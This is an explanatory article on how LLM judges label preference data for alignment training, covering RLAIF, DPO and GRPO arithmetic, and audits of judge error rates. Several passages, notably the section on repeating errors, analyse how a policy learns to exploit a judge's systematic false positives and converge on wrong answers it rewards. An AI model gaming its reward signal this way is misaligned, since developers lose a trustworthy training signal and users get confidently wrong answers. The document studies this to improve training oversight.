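# Judge models as labellers of preference data, and how their accuracy limits alignment training

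## How a judge's verdict becomes a training label

Alignment training is the stage of building a language model in which developers train it to give answers that people want. It requires labels that record which answers are good and which are bad. Human annotators used to supply most of these labels, but now a second language model, called the judge, often does. The judge receives a question with one or more answers and returns a verdict, such as "correct" or "incorrect". Researchers call the model being trained the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. The policy writes answers, the judge labels them, and the training algorithm uses the labels to change which answers the policy is likely to write again. Judges are sometimes wrong, and the algorithm treats wrong verdicts the same way as right ones.

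The most obvious reason to use a judge anyway is money. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) estimated that labels from a language model cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. Another reason is the number of answers to grade. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on training a model for mathematics, describes a run with about 144,000 questions and 64 sampled answers to each, which makes more than nine million answers in one pass through the questions. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), some teams send the hard cases to people and the bulk to a model.

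A script can compare a final number with an answer key or run code against tests, but it cannot grade an essay. For tasks that no simple program can check, a learned model has to supply the training signal (*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, 2026). Scripts can also fail on tasks that look easy to check. *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies by Gupta and Joshi (2026), gives the example of a string-matching program that treats "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers.

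### Origins

The use of judge models as labellers grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which annotators choose between two answers, a separate reward model learns to predict their choices, and the policy then trains to score well with the reward model. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) kept this procedure but used a judge model instead of annotators to label harmlessness. The judge received a conversation, two candidate replies as options A and B, and one of 16 written principles, such as an instruction to pick the less harmful reply. The probabilities the judge gave the two options became the label. The team produced 182,831 comparisons this way and mixed them with 135,296 human comparisons on helpfulness. They named the method reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

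Part of their motive was to prepare for models that people can no longer supervise unaided. They said this would work only if the supervisor's capability grew in step with that of the model it supervises.

Lee and colleagues at Google isolated the effect of swapping human labels for AI ones, which Bai and colleagues had not done. For summaries, human evaluators preferred the policy trained on AI labels to its starting point 71% of the time, and the policy trained on human labels 73% of the time. The two policies tied when compared directly. But the quality of summaries and dialogue is largely a matter of taste, so a tie there is weak evidence about whether a judge can tell a true answer from a false one. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) found that much of the apparent gain from AI feedback arose because developers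 had used a weak model to write the example answers and a strong one to judge. Training a model to imitate the strong model's answers worked as well or better.

From 2024 on, developers also used judges in large-scale reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes using fixed rules for answers that rules could check, and a reward model for free-form answers and creative writing. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes using model-based checkers for science and mathematics as well, because they beat a rule-based mathematics checker by 2.0% on average in a 450-step comparison.

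### One question through the pipeline

Suppose the question is in what year the Suez Canal opened. The true answer is 1869. The policy answers four times, with some randomness in its choice of words, and the judge gives each answer a verdict. (The example is invented.)

| Answer | In truth | Judge's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A. "The canal opened in 1869." | correct | correct |
| B. "It opened in 1859, under Ferdinand de Lesseps." | incorrect | correct |
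| C. "November 1869, with a ceremony at Port Said." | correct | incorrect |
| D. "It opened in 1882." | incorrect | incorrect |

The judge made two mistakes. Digging began in 1859, which makes B plausible, and C contains a detail that the judge could not confirm.

The pipeline now builds preference pairs. Each pair joins an answer that the judge accepted, the "chosen" one, to an answer that it turned down, the "rejected" one. Four pairs are possible here:

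- A over D puts a correct answer above an incorrect one, as intended.
- A over C ranks two correct answers, so it teaches nothing about the date.
- B over D ranks two incorrect answers, and training will make 1859 more likely.
- B over C is a reversed pair: the chosen answer is false and the rejected one true.

Nothing in the finished dataset distinguishes the fourth pair from the first. If the judge had given all four answers the same verdict, the question would have produced no pairs and dropped out of training.

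### Two ways to be wrong

Accepting B is a false positive, and rejecting C is a false negative. The table below sorts 1,000 hypothetical verdicts on 600 correct and 400 incorrect answers.

| | Judge marks it correct | Judge marks it incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is correct | 540 true positives | 60 false negatives |
| Answer is incorrect | 80 false positives | 320 true negatives |

The false positive rate is the share of incorrect answers that the judge marks correct, here 80 out of 400, or 20%. The false negative rate is the share of correct answers that it marks incorrect, here 60 out of 600, or 10%. Some papers instead report sensitivity, which is 1 minus the false negative rate, and specificity, which is 1 minus the false positive rate.

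Accuracy, which is 86% in this table, can overstate how useful a judge is. A judge that marked every answer correct would still score 60% on these 1,000 answers, but its verdicts would give the developer no information. Youden's index (J) corrects for this by subtracting the sum of the two error rates from 1. The judge in the table has a J of 0.7, while the judge that accepts everything has a J of 0. The judge in the Suez example also has a J of 0, because it misjudged one of two correct answers and one of two incorrect ones, and it produced as many reversed pairs as sound ones, one of each.

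These definitions require an agreed meaning of "correct", and Gupta and Joshi note that someone has to choose it. If the developer wants valid reasoning, a right final answer reached through faulty steps also counts as a false positive.

When a judge chooses between two answers, neither choice is naturally the "positive" case. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) defines the positive case as a human preference for the answer from one chosen model, Alpaca-13B. More often, researchers just report how frequently the judge and the human pick the same answer.

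### A factuality judge in practice

*Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, as a strict binary judge. The judge's prompt contains the question, one answer and a list of ten faults, which run from factual errors and invented names to vague reasoning and missing critical facts. The judge returns 0 if the answer is fully factual and precise, and 1 if it has any fault, including being vague, incomplete or unverifiable. This rule should let fewer false answers through but also reject more true ones, possibly including answers like Answer C, with its ceremony at Port Said.

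The team started from Skywork, a public collection of about 80,000 preference pairs with labels from people and models, rather than sampling new answers from the policy. They had GPT-4o-mini mark both answers in each pair, and swapped the two where the chosen answer had a fault and the rejected one had none. They then added answers that a model had deliberately corrupted and balanced the mixture, which left 45,000 pairs. In 20,000 of them, only the chosen answer was factual; in 15,000 both were, and in 10,000 neither was.

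For Qwen2-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, swapping alone reduced the share of answers with serious factual problems from 23.8% after ordinary preference training to 17.6% after training on the reordered pairs. GPT-4o-mini labelled the pairs and also graded these results, though with a less strict prompt, so it could have missed the same kinds of error both times. Chaduvula and colleagues acknowledge this risk. On a sample, they found a correlation of 0.8 between GPT-4o-mini's assessments and human annotations, which supports its grading in general but gives less support to the strict yes-or-no labels.

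### What the designer decides

GPT-4o-mini judged one answer at a time, which is called pointwise judging. In pairwise judging, the model receives two answers and picks the better one. *SCAN* (2025), a paper on evaluating models, cites earlier studies which found that pairwise judging is usually more reliable. However, the number of comparisons grows quickly with the number of answers. Eight answers need eight pointwise verdicts, but 28 comparisons to cover every pair. A pairwise judge also has to pick a winner, so given answers B and D, it must prefer one of two false dates, while a pointwise judge could reject both.

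The order of the two answers can also affect the choice, especially with small judges. Lee and colleagues ran each comparison twice, with the order reversed, and averaged the results. Their labels were probabilities, such as 0.6 for one answer and 0.4 for the other, which preserve some of the judge's uncertainty. Bai and colleagues found that such soft labels worked much better than all-or-nothing ones. When they had the judge reason step by step first, its probabilities moved to nearly 0 or 1, and they had to limit them to between 0.4 and 0.6.

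A designer can also give the judge a trusted reference answer. The judge then has to check whether "November 1869" matches "1869", which is much easier than having to recall when the Suez Canal opened. Across 11 open models that scored answers one at a time, a reference raised agreement with human preferences from 67.8% to 73.6%, according to *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026). The gain can carry over into training. In *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025), policies rewarded by a judge with reference answers averaged 63.0% on the tests, against 58.5% for policies rewarded by a rule-based matcher.

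For many questions, however, nobody has a reference answer. Reference-free judging covers those questions but relies entirely on the judge's own knowledge. Some methods provide a partial substitute for a reference. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) gives the judge the document the question came from. For open-ended requests, *MiniMax-M1* (2025) used a tournament to pick one good answer per request and had the judge compare every new answer with it. The chosen answer sets a standard for quality, but nobody has verified that it is true.

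The last decision is which model to use as the judge. It is usually a separate model that is stronger than the policy, but Lee and colleagues still saw improvement when the judge was no larger than the policy, and some pipelines use the policy to judge its own answers.

### What DPO does with a pair

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*, trains the policy on the pairs directly, with no separate reward model. For one pair, the quantity that training tries to make small is

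$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_w) - g(y_l)\,]\big)$$

Here $y_w$ is the chosen answer ("w" for winner) and $y_l$ is the rejected one. The function $g(y) = \log\,[\,p(y)/p_0(y)\,]$ measures how much more likely an answer $y$ has become. $p(y)$ is the policy's current probability of giving that answer, and $p_0(y)$ is the answer's probability under a frozen reference model, normally a copy of the policy from before training. $\beta$ controls how closely the policy has to stay to the reference model, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

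The judge's label determines only which answer is $y_w$ and which is $y_l$ in this formula. Each training step raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, so a reversed pair trains the model to favour the worse answer. The standard loss also does not account for how sure the judge was.

The size of the push varies from pair to pair. Rafailov and colleagues show that each pair carries a weight of

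$$\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_l) - g(y_w)\,]\big)$$

This weight is one half at the start, when the policy and the frozen copy are identical, and it grows as the policy moves towards the rejected answer. This is useful when the label is correct, because training then concentrates on pairs the policy still gets wrong. But reversed pairs can also gain weight, because the formula cannot distinguish a wrong policy from a wrong label. If the policy has learned from other examples that the canal opened in 1869, it leans against the label "B over C", and the weight on that pair rises.

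In the basic recipe, the judge labels all the pairs before training starts, and the pairs then stay fixed. A developer can therefore check them for mistakes in advance. But as training proceeds, the policy's answers may become less and less like those in the pairs, as *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) describes.

### What GRPO does with a verdict

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which first appeared in *DeepSeekMath*, needs no pairs. It is a form of reinforcement learning: the policy samples a group of $G$ answers to a question, each answer receives a reward, and the algorithm compares each reward with the rest of the group. With a binary judge the reward $r_i$ of answer $i$ is 1 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect". The advantage of that answer is

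$$A_i = \frac{r_i - m}{s}$$

where $m$ is the average of the group's $G$ rewards and $s$ their standard deviation, a measure of spread. Training makes every token (roughly, every word) of an answer more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

The rewards for the Suez answers are 1, 1, 0 and 0. Their mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so A and B get an advantage of +1, while C and D get −1. With a perfect judge, A and C would have got +1. If all the answers in a group get the same verdict, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that question.

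Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare verdicts more weight. If all eight sampled answers to a hard question are wrong, a perfect judge would reject them all, and every advantage would be zero. If the judge accepts one by mistake, that answer gets an advantage of about +2.6, the largest that binary rewards allow in a group of eight, and the other seven get about −0.4 each. In a group of 64, the size in the DeepSeekMath run, the wrongly accepted answer would get about +7.9. A later variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division, which reduces the effect but still rewards the wrong answer.

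In GRPO, the judge also labels new answers in every round of training. These answers change as the policy changes, partly in response to the judge's earlier verdicts. Gupta and Joshi observe that GRPO amplifies whatever the checker accepts, including false positives. So if the judge repeatedly makes the mistake of accepting one kind of answer, the policy can produce more answers of that kind for it to label.

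## Theory: how verdict errors become wrong pairs and a weaker training signal

In the Suez example, four answers and two mistakes gave one sound pair and one reversed pair. Over many answers, the mix becomes predictable and depends on the policy's success rate $p$ on the question (the chance that a sampled answer is correct), the judge's false positive rate $f_+$ and its false negative rate $f_-$.

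### From verdicts to pairs

The judge accepts an answer either because the answer is correct and the judge recognises it, or because the answer is incorrect and slips through. The share of answers that the judge marks correct is therefore

$$a = p(1-f_-) + (1-p)f_+$$

The "chosen" answer in a preference pair comes from this accepted share, and the "rejected" one from the remaining $1-a$. By Bayes' rule, the chance $c$ that a chosen answer is truly correct and the chance $d$ that a rejected answer is truly incorrect are

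$$c = \frac{p(1-f_-)}{a} \qquad\qquad d = \frac{(1-p)(1-f_+)}{1-a}$$

Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, use the same expression for $c$ as the accuracy of a system that keeps only accepted answers. Multiplying the chances gives the shares of the four kinds of pair:

| Kind of pair | Share | Written out |
|---|---|---|
| Right way round | $cd$ | $p(1-p)(1-f_-)(1-f_+)\,/\,a(1-a)$ |
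| Reversed | $(1-c)(1-d)$ | $p(1-p)f_+f_-\,/\,a(1-a)$ |
| Both correct | $c(1-d)$ | $p^2(1-f_-)f_-\,/\,a(1-a)$ |
| Both incorrect | $(1-c)d$ | $(1-p)^2f_+(1-f_+)\,/\,a(1-a)$ |

The multiplication assumes that the judge's errors are independent given correctness, meaning that every wrong answer has the same chance of acceptance, whatever it contains and whatever verdicts the other answers received. Rautenberg and Schippkus (2026), in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Reducing Contextual Hallucinations in LLMs*, make this assumption for a pipeline that repeats a question in fresh context windows and has a judge check each answer separately. They tested their formulas on three word-extraction tasks with 10,000 runs of the pipeline, and the rate at which it selected a wrong answer matched the prediction. Because their judge was a simulation that flipped the true verdict at random a quarter of the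 time, the match confirms the arithmetic but doesn't show whether real judges err this way.

They probably do so only in part. A judge that finds 1859 a plausible date for the canal will tend to do so again, and *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) treats repeated verdicts on one answer as dependent. The independent case is still the natural starting point, because it shows the effect of error rates alone.

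### Hard questions and easy questions

According to Gupta and Joshi, Cai and colleagues measured a false positive rate of 33.6% and a false negative rate of 16.2% for a language-model judge on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. These rates give a J of 0.502. The table applies them to a hard question, which the policy answers correctly 20% of the time, and to an easier one, which it answers correctly 70% of the time.

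| | Hard question ($p=0.2$) | Easier question ($p=0.7$) |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen answer is truly correct | 38% | 85% |
| Rejected answer is truly incorrect | 94% | 64% |
| Pair is right way round | 36% | 54% |
| Pair is reversed | 4% | 5% |
| Both answers incorrect | 58% | 9% |
| Both answers correct | 2% | 31% |

With the same judge, most pairs from the hard question put one wrong answer above another, while the typical bad pair from the easier question ranks two correct answers. A developer who checked the judge on easy questions and then used it on hard ones would therefore get many more wrong answers labelled "chosen" than they expected from the check, even if both error rates stayed the same.

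Reversed pairs are rare in both columns because each one requires two mistakes, a false positive and a false negative. If either error rate is zero, there are no reversed pairs. Difficulty changes how many pairs contrast a correct answer with an incorrect one, but not the share of those pairs that are reversed. The factor $p(1-p)/a(1-a)$ appears in both rows of the formula table and cancels when we compute that share, so this judge reverses 8.9% of such pairs at every success rate.

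Subtracting the reversed share from the right-way-round share gives the net advantage of sound pairs. Since $(1-f_-)(1-f_+) - f_+f_-$ simplifies to $1-f_+-f_-$, which is J, the difference is

$$\text{right way round} - \text{reversed} = \frac{J\,p(1-p)}{a(1-a)}$$

For the judge above, this is 33% on the hard question and 49% on the easier one. For a judge with a J of 0, it is 0% on every question.

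$a$ depends on which error the judge makes, so J alone does not determine the quality of the pairs. Take two judges with a J of 0.5. The strict one rejects every wrong answer and half of the correct ones, and the lenient one accepts every correct answer and half of the wrong ones. At a success rate of 20%, 89% of the strict judge's pairs prefer a correct answer to a wrong one, against 33% of the lenient judge's. From four sampled answers, either judge yields 0.96 such pairs on average, but the strict judge adds 0.12 pairs of two correct answers, whereas the lenient one adds 1.92 pairs of two wrong answers. At a success rate of 70%, the lenient judge's pairs are better, with 82% preferring a correct answer to a wrong one, against 46% for the strict judge. A strict prompt, like the one Chaduvula and colleagues gave their factuality judge, therefore suits questions that the policy usually gets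 wrong.

### Flipped labels in DPO

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, model noisy labels as true preferences that chance reverses with probability $\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is below one half. What this does to DPO follows from the loss for a single pair. Let $u$ be the margin by which the policy has come to favour the better answer, that is, $\beta$ times the difference between $g$ for the better answer and $g$ for the worse one. A sound label contributes $-\log\sigma(u)$ to the loss, and a flipped label contributes $-\log\sigma(-u)$. On average the loss is

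$$-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(u) - \varepsilon\log\sigma(-u)$$

and its slope with respect to $u$ is $\sigma(u)-(1-\varepsilon)$. At the start of training $u$ is zero and $\sigma(u)$ is one half, so the slope is $-(1-2\varepsilon)/2$. With clean labels it would be $-1/2$. Random flips thus shrink the initial gradient by a factor of $1-2\varepsilon$. At the 8.9% of the example judge, 82% of the push remains. At 25% half of it remains, and at 50% nothing does.

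The average loss is lowest where the slope reaches zero, at

$$u = \log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

For a flip rate of 8.9%, this best-fitting margin is about 2.3. With clean labels, no finite margin is best, because the loss keeps falling as the margin grows. The best-fitting margin under noisy labels is still positive for every $\varepsilon$ below one half, so the policy ranks the two answers correctly. A margin of 2.3 is also large in practice. If $\beta$ is 0.1, it means that training has multiplied the odds of the better answer over the worse one by about ten billion.

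This calculation averages over many labels for the same kind of pair. A real dataset often has one label per pair, and a large policy can memorise the wrong ones. More data helps with that. Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the policy's error is at most proportional to

$$\frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}\sqrt{\frac{k}{n}}$$

where $k$ is the number of parameters and $n$ the number of pairs. To offset the noise, a developer needs about $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many pairs, which is 1.5 times as many at a flip rate of 8.9%, four times at 25% and 25 times at 40%. The proof covers a simplified class of policies and a version of DPO that corrects for a known flip rate. It also requires the starting policy's answers to cover the relevant range of features.

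Pairs of two wrong answers have no contrast between right and wrong. When the judge errs at random, it is as likely to choose B over D as D over B, so the pushes from these pairs cancel out on average. The pairs only add noise and take up space in the dataset. Averaged over all pairs, the example judge's initial push towards correct answers is 33% of a perfect judge's on the hard question and 49% on the easier one, the same figures as the net advantage of sound pairs.

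*How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025) extends the analysis to a wider family of losses that includes DPO, with a guarantee that depends on the noise rate and the data distribution. It covers only fixed datasets, not feedback that arrives during training, as in GRPO.

### Noisy verdicts in GRPO

In GRPO, a correct answer earns an average reward of $1-f_-$ from a noisy judge and an incorrect one earns $f_+$. The average over a large group is $a$. Subtracting it, as the algorithm does, leaves

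$$\text{correct: } (1-f_-)-a = J(1-p) \qquad\qquad \text{incorrect: } f_+-a = -Jp$$

A perfect judge would give $1-p$ and $-p$. Subtracting the group mean removes the reward that every answer receives through false positives, leaving the perfect judge's signal multiplied by J. Gupta and Joshi point out that this scaling is exact only when the algorithm subtracts the mean and does no further normalisation, as in Dr. GRPO.

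Standard GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which for a large group is $\sqrt{a(1-a)}$. The gap between the average advantage of a correct answer and that of an incorrect one then becomes

$$\frac{J}{\sqrt{a(1-a)}}$$

Noise does more harm on hard questions because the division gives rare verdicts more weight. The policy rarely succeeds on these questions, so a perfect judge would give its successes extra weight. False positives make acceptance common, which removes most of that extra weight. With the example judge, the gap is 50% of what it would be with a perfect judge when the success rate is 70%, 40% when it is 20%, and 23% when it is 5%.

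### Learning, drift and collapse

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, followed this signal through a whole training run. They treated each question as a bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several options and sees a reward. The options are the recurring ways in which a policy solves, or fails to solve, the question. In the simplest version there is one correct option and one incorrect one, and the success rate changes over time as

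$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \eta\,\frac{J}{\sqrt{a(1-a)}}\,\big[p(1-p)\big]^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The squared factor is small when $p$ is near 0 or 1, so a policy learns slowly from questions that it nearly always fails or nearly always solves. If it never produces a correct answer, training cannot start, whatever the judge does.

Every factor on the right except J is positive when the success rate is between 0 and 1, so the sign of J determines whether the success rate rises or falls. When J is above zero, the success rate rises towards 100%. When J is zero, it changes only through random sampling. When J is below zero, the judge rewards wrong answers more often than right ones, and the success rate falls towards 0%.

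As long as J is positive, its size affects the speed of learning but not the final result. This is the paper's "rate, not fate" argument. Rad and colleagues estimate that a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps needed. The slowdown can be much greater late in training. Under a perfect judge, the remaining share of wrong answers is inversely proportional to the square of the number of steps, so ten times as many steps leave a hundredth of the errors. If the judge has any false negatives, the share is inversely proportional to the number of steps itself, so the same improvement takes a hundred times as many steps.

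They tested the predictions by training Qwen2.5-3B, an open model with three billion parameters, to write Python programs for 10,239 problems with unit tests. They treated the test results as the truth and flipped them at random to reach a chosen pair of error rates. They ran each pair of rates five times for 1,410 steps, with eight answers per problem. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the 594 validation problems on its first attempt.

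| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The direction of learning changed at J = 0, as predicted. The experiment gives weaker support to the claim about where training ends up, because every noisy run was still below the clean one when training stopped, and Rad and colleagues leave open where the curves would have ended. The collapse at J = −0.1 was also far steeper than such a slightly negative value would suggest. One possible reason Rad and colleagues mention is that a failing policy may write longer answers, which get no reward if they exceed the length limit, and this would lower the effective J further.

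The two settings with a J of 0.3 show that false positives do more harm than false negatives here. The formula for the gap accounts for this. At a success rate of 12.8%, the judge with only false negatives accepts about 4% of answers and the judge with only false positives accepts about 74%. The first judge's rewards have a much smaller spread, which makes its gap 2.3 times as large. This figure is only a rough guide because it uses one average success rate for problems of very different difficulty, but it agrees with the comparison of strict and lenient judges for preference pairs. On problems that are easy for the policy, the formula would give the lenient judge the larger gap.

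Many training runs also include a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, known as a KL penalty, and this changes the conclusion about the destination. Rad and colleagues show that the success rate then settles at a point $p^*$ where the reward and the penalty balance:

$$\log\frac{p^*}{1-p^*} - \log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} = k\,\frac{J}{\sqrt{a(1-a)}}\,p^*(1-p^*)$$

Here $p_0$ is the success rate of the starting policy, $a$ is the share accepted at $p^*$, and $k$ measures the strength of the reward relative to the penalty. With $p_0$ at 20% and $k$ at 10, the equation gives a success rate of 87% under a perfect judge and 70% under the example judge. With a penalty, even purely random errors lower the final result, and so does a limit on the number of steps.

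J does not fully predict whether training will be stable either. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, collapsed when researchers inverted the rewards on 30% of the questions. The overall J was 0.4, and the theory predicts only slower learning at that value.

### Errors that repeat

So far the judge's errors have been random, meaning that the chance of an error depended only on whether the answer was correct. A systematic error depends on some other property of the answer, such as its format or a particular word. Gupta and Joshi stress that a policy can learn to trigger or avoid systematic errors but not random ones. They call a systematic false positive exploitable when the policy can produce the trigger often enough for training to reinforce it.

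In the Suez question, suppose the policy answers 1869 in 20% of cases, 1859 in 20%, and other wrong years in 60%. The judge accepts 1869 83.8% of the time, as before, but it now accepts 1859 every time and the other wrong years only 11.5% of the time. Its overall false positive rate is still 33.6% and its J is still 0.502, so an audit that measured only overall error rates would give the same result as before.

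In training, however, accuracy rises only at first, when both 1869 and 1859 become more common because both earn more than the average reward. Because 1859 earns the most, without a penalty the policy eventually gives that answer nearly every time. As 1859 replaces the other wrong years, the judge's false positive rate rises, because the judge always accepts 1859. Once 1859 makes up about 82% of the wrong answers, the false positive rate exceeds 83.8% and J turns negative. This happens without any change in the judge itself, and a J measured before training would not have predicted it.

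The same problem arises in DPO. If the judge prefers the better answer with probability $q$, the margin that best fits its labels is $\log(q/(1-q))$. Random flips give every pair the same $q$, above one half, so the policy still ranks every pair correctly. A systematic bias pushes $q$ below one half for some kinds of pair, making the margin negative. If the judge picks the wrong answer, 1859, over the correct one, 1869, in 80% of comparisons, the policy that best fits the labels also prefers 1859.

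More labels make this worse in one respect, since they bring the policy closer to the judge's view. According to *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026), DPO on a judge's labels targets the judge's preferences, which may differ systematically from people's, and mixing in a small number of human labels does not in general correct the bias. In the Suez case, suppose that people always choose 1869 and supply 10% of the labels on such pairs. Only 28% of the labels then favour the true date, and people would have to supply more than 37.5% before the best-fitting margin changed sign.

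A judge's ability can therefore limit training in two ways. Random error mostly slows the policy's improvement, and a developer can compensate with more data or more training steps, as far as the budget and the KL penalty allow. Systematic error limits how good the final policy can be, however much data there is.

### Picking the best of many samples

A developer can also use a judge without any training, by sampling many answers and keeping one that the judge rates highly. This is simple enough for exact results, and it gives a number to the limit that systematic error sets. (When the judge is the policy itself, the gain from such selection is the generation-verification gap.)

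Dorner and colleagues compare best-of-N, which samples N answers and returns the one with the highest score, with rejection sampling, which samples until an answer scores above a threshold. For the same average number of samples, rejection sampling does at least as well as best-of-N under mild conditions, but both methods approach the same accuracy as the number of samples grows.

That limit depends on how the judge behaves at its very strictest. Raising the threshold lowers the false positive rate and also the share of correct answers that pass. The curve that plots the second quantity against the first is the ROC curve. Let $s$ be its slope at the origin: how many times more likely a correct answer is than an incorrect one to clear an extremely high threshold. If the curve starts at the origin, the limiting accuracy is

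$$\frac{s\,p}{s\,p + (1-p)}$$

With a success rate of 20% and a slope of 10, selection can never exceed 71%, and reaching 95% would require a slope of 76. The limit is 100% if and only if the judge scores some correct answers higher than every incorrect one.

A judge that outputs only "correct" or "incorrect" cannot be made stricter by raising a threshold. Choosing at random among the answers it accepts gives an accuracy of $c$, which is 38% for the example judge on the hard question. More samples make it more likely that the judge accepts at least one answer, but they do not make the accepted answers more likely to be correct. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* shows that this ceiling can be hard to notice with few samples. Compared with a judge that has no false positives, the loss in success with N samples is at most N times the average false positive rate. With five samples, a false positive rate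 of 1% lowers success by at most five percentage points, so the false positives may seem harmless until the developer draws hundreds of samples.

A judge's accuracy with few samples is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy with many. Dorner and colleagues prove that, for any results observed up to a given sample budget, some judges would produce the same or nearly the same results and then approach 0% accuracy as the budget grows, while others would approach 100%. Small budgets reveal how a judge behaves with a lenient threshold, which places almost no constraint on the strictest verdicts that results at large budgets depend on. The team saw this on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with answers from Qwen3-1.7B. Judges with 4 billion and 32 billion parameters performed equally well when the system drew few samples, but a gap opened between them as the number grew.

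They also connect the ceiling to reinforcement learning with a KL penalty and a yes-or-no reward. They prove that as the penalty shrinks to zero, the best possible policy becomes the starting policy restricted to answers the judge accepts. For the example judge on the hard question, this policy would be correct 38% of the time, whereas in the bandit model of Rad and colleagues, the success rate climbs to 100% with the same error rates.

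The two results differ because they assume different kinds of error. Rad and colleagues draw a new random verdict each time an answer is judged, so a wrong answer is rewarded about one time in three and a correct one about five times in six. Moving towards correct answers therefore always raises the policy's average reward. Dorner and colleagues give each answer a fixed score. A wrong answer that passes the threshold passes every time and gets the same reward as a correct one, so the reward doesn't push the policy away from it.

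## Audits: how often judges mislabel answers

The formulas for preference pairs and training signals assume that the judge's two error rates are known. To measure these rates, researchers collect answers from one or more models, establish which answers are correct, and compare the judge's verdicts with these trusted labels. The measured rates depend heavily on which answers they collect and how accurate the trusted labels are.

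### Where the trusted labels come from

In some audits, experts read the answers. *VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,989 university-level and academic competition questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, answered each question, averaging 4,553 tokens per answer. Two annotators compared every answer with a reference answer, and a reviewer checked their labels. The annotators' agreement scores ranged from 0.88 to 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement.

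Agreement among human graders can be much lower. For *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) recruited financial professionals to write 160 questions on business and finance, with reference answers. They added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, an older benchmark, and had six models answer all 200. Three people then graded each of the 1,200 answers, marking an answer incorrect if it contained any mistake. All three gave the same clear verdict on only 54% of the answers. The team dropped the 14% on which the graders reached no consensus or were unsure. These are probably among the hardest answers to judge, so the judge models' results on the rest may somewhat overstate their accuracy.

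Other audits check labels against an answer key, which is cheaper, but the key can contain errors too. Krumdick and colleagues checked GPT-4's reference answers to the 40 MT-Bench questions and found that 15 were wrong or reached the right result through invalid reasoning. The program that compares an answer with the key can also fail. In their survey, Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of rewritten answers, all mathematically identical to the key. Gupta and Joshi also put the share of wrong labels at about 20% in PRM800K, a large collection of human verdicts on the steps of mathematical solutions.

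If 5% of the trusted labels are wrong at random, even a perfect judge will seem to err on 5% of answers. Very low measured error rates are therefore hard to interpret. If the judge's mistakes match those in the trusted labels, which is more likely when another model produced the labels, the audit will understate the judge's error rate.

### False positives and false negatives

The example judge in the earlier calculations, a language model that checked answers to MATH-500, comes from Cai, Wang and colleagues' *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025). They wanted to correct training for a checker's mistakes. They expected rule-based checkers to reject correct answers in an unexpected format, and language models to accept wrong solutions because of superficial cues. Their measurements fit this expectation, since the rule-based checker accepted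 no wrong answers.

The table compares these two checkers with four others. The first three rows give rates that Gupta and Joshi collected. The last three come from Li and colleagues, who published accuracy and recall (the share of correct answers that a judge accepts). Because 45% of the answers in their data were correct, accuracy and recall also imply an approximate false positive rate.

| Judge | Answers judged | False positive rate | False negative rate | J |
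|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model judge | MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
| Rule-based checker | MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model | Calibration sets with corrupted wrong answers | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |
| Qwen3-14B | Expert-level science and mathematics | about 11% | 6.3% | about 0.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | Expert-level science and mathematics | about 20% | 9.7% | about 0.7 |
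| xVerify-9B-C, trained as a checker | Expert-level science and mathematics | about 7% | 11.3% | about 0.8 |

On MATH-500, AceMath-7B-RM and the language-model judge err in opposite directions, much like the strict and lenient judges in the earlier calculations. If a policy answers a question correctly 20% of the time, 88% of the answers AceMath accepts would be correct, compared with 38% for the language-model judge. The AceMath figure may be too high, because the wrong answers in its test were artificial corruptions, which could be easier to spot than a policy's own mistakes.

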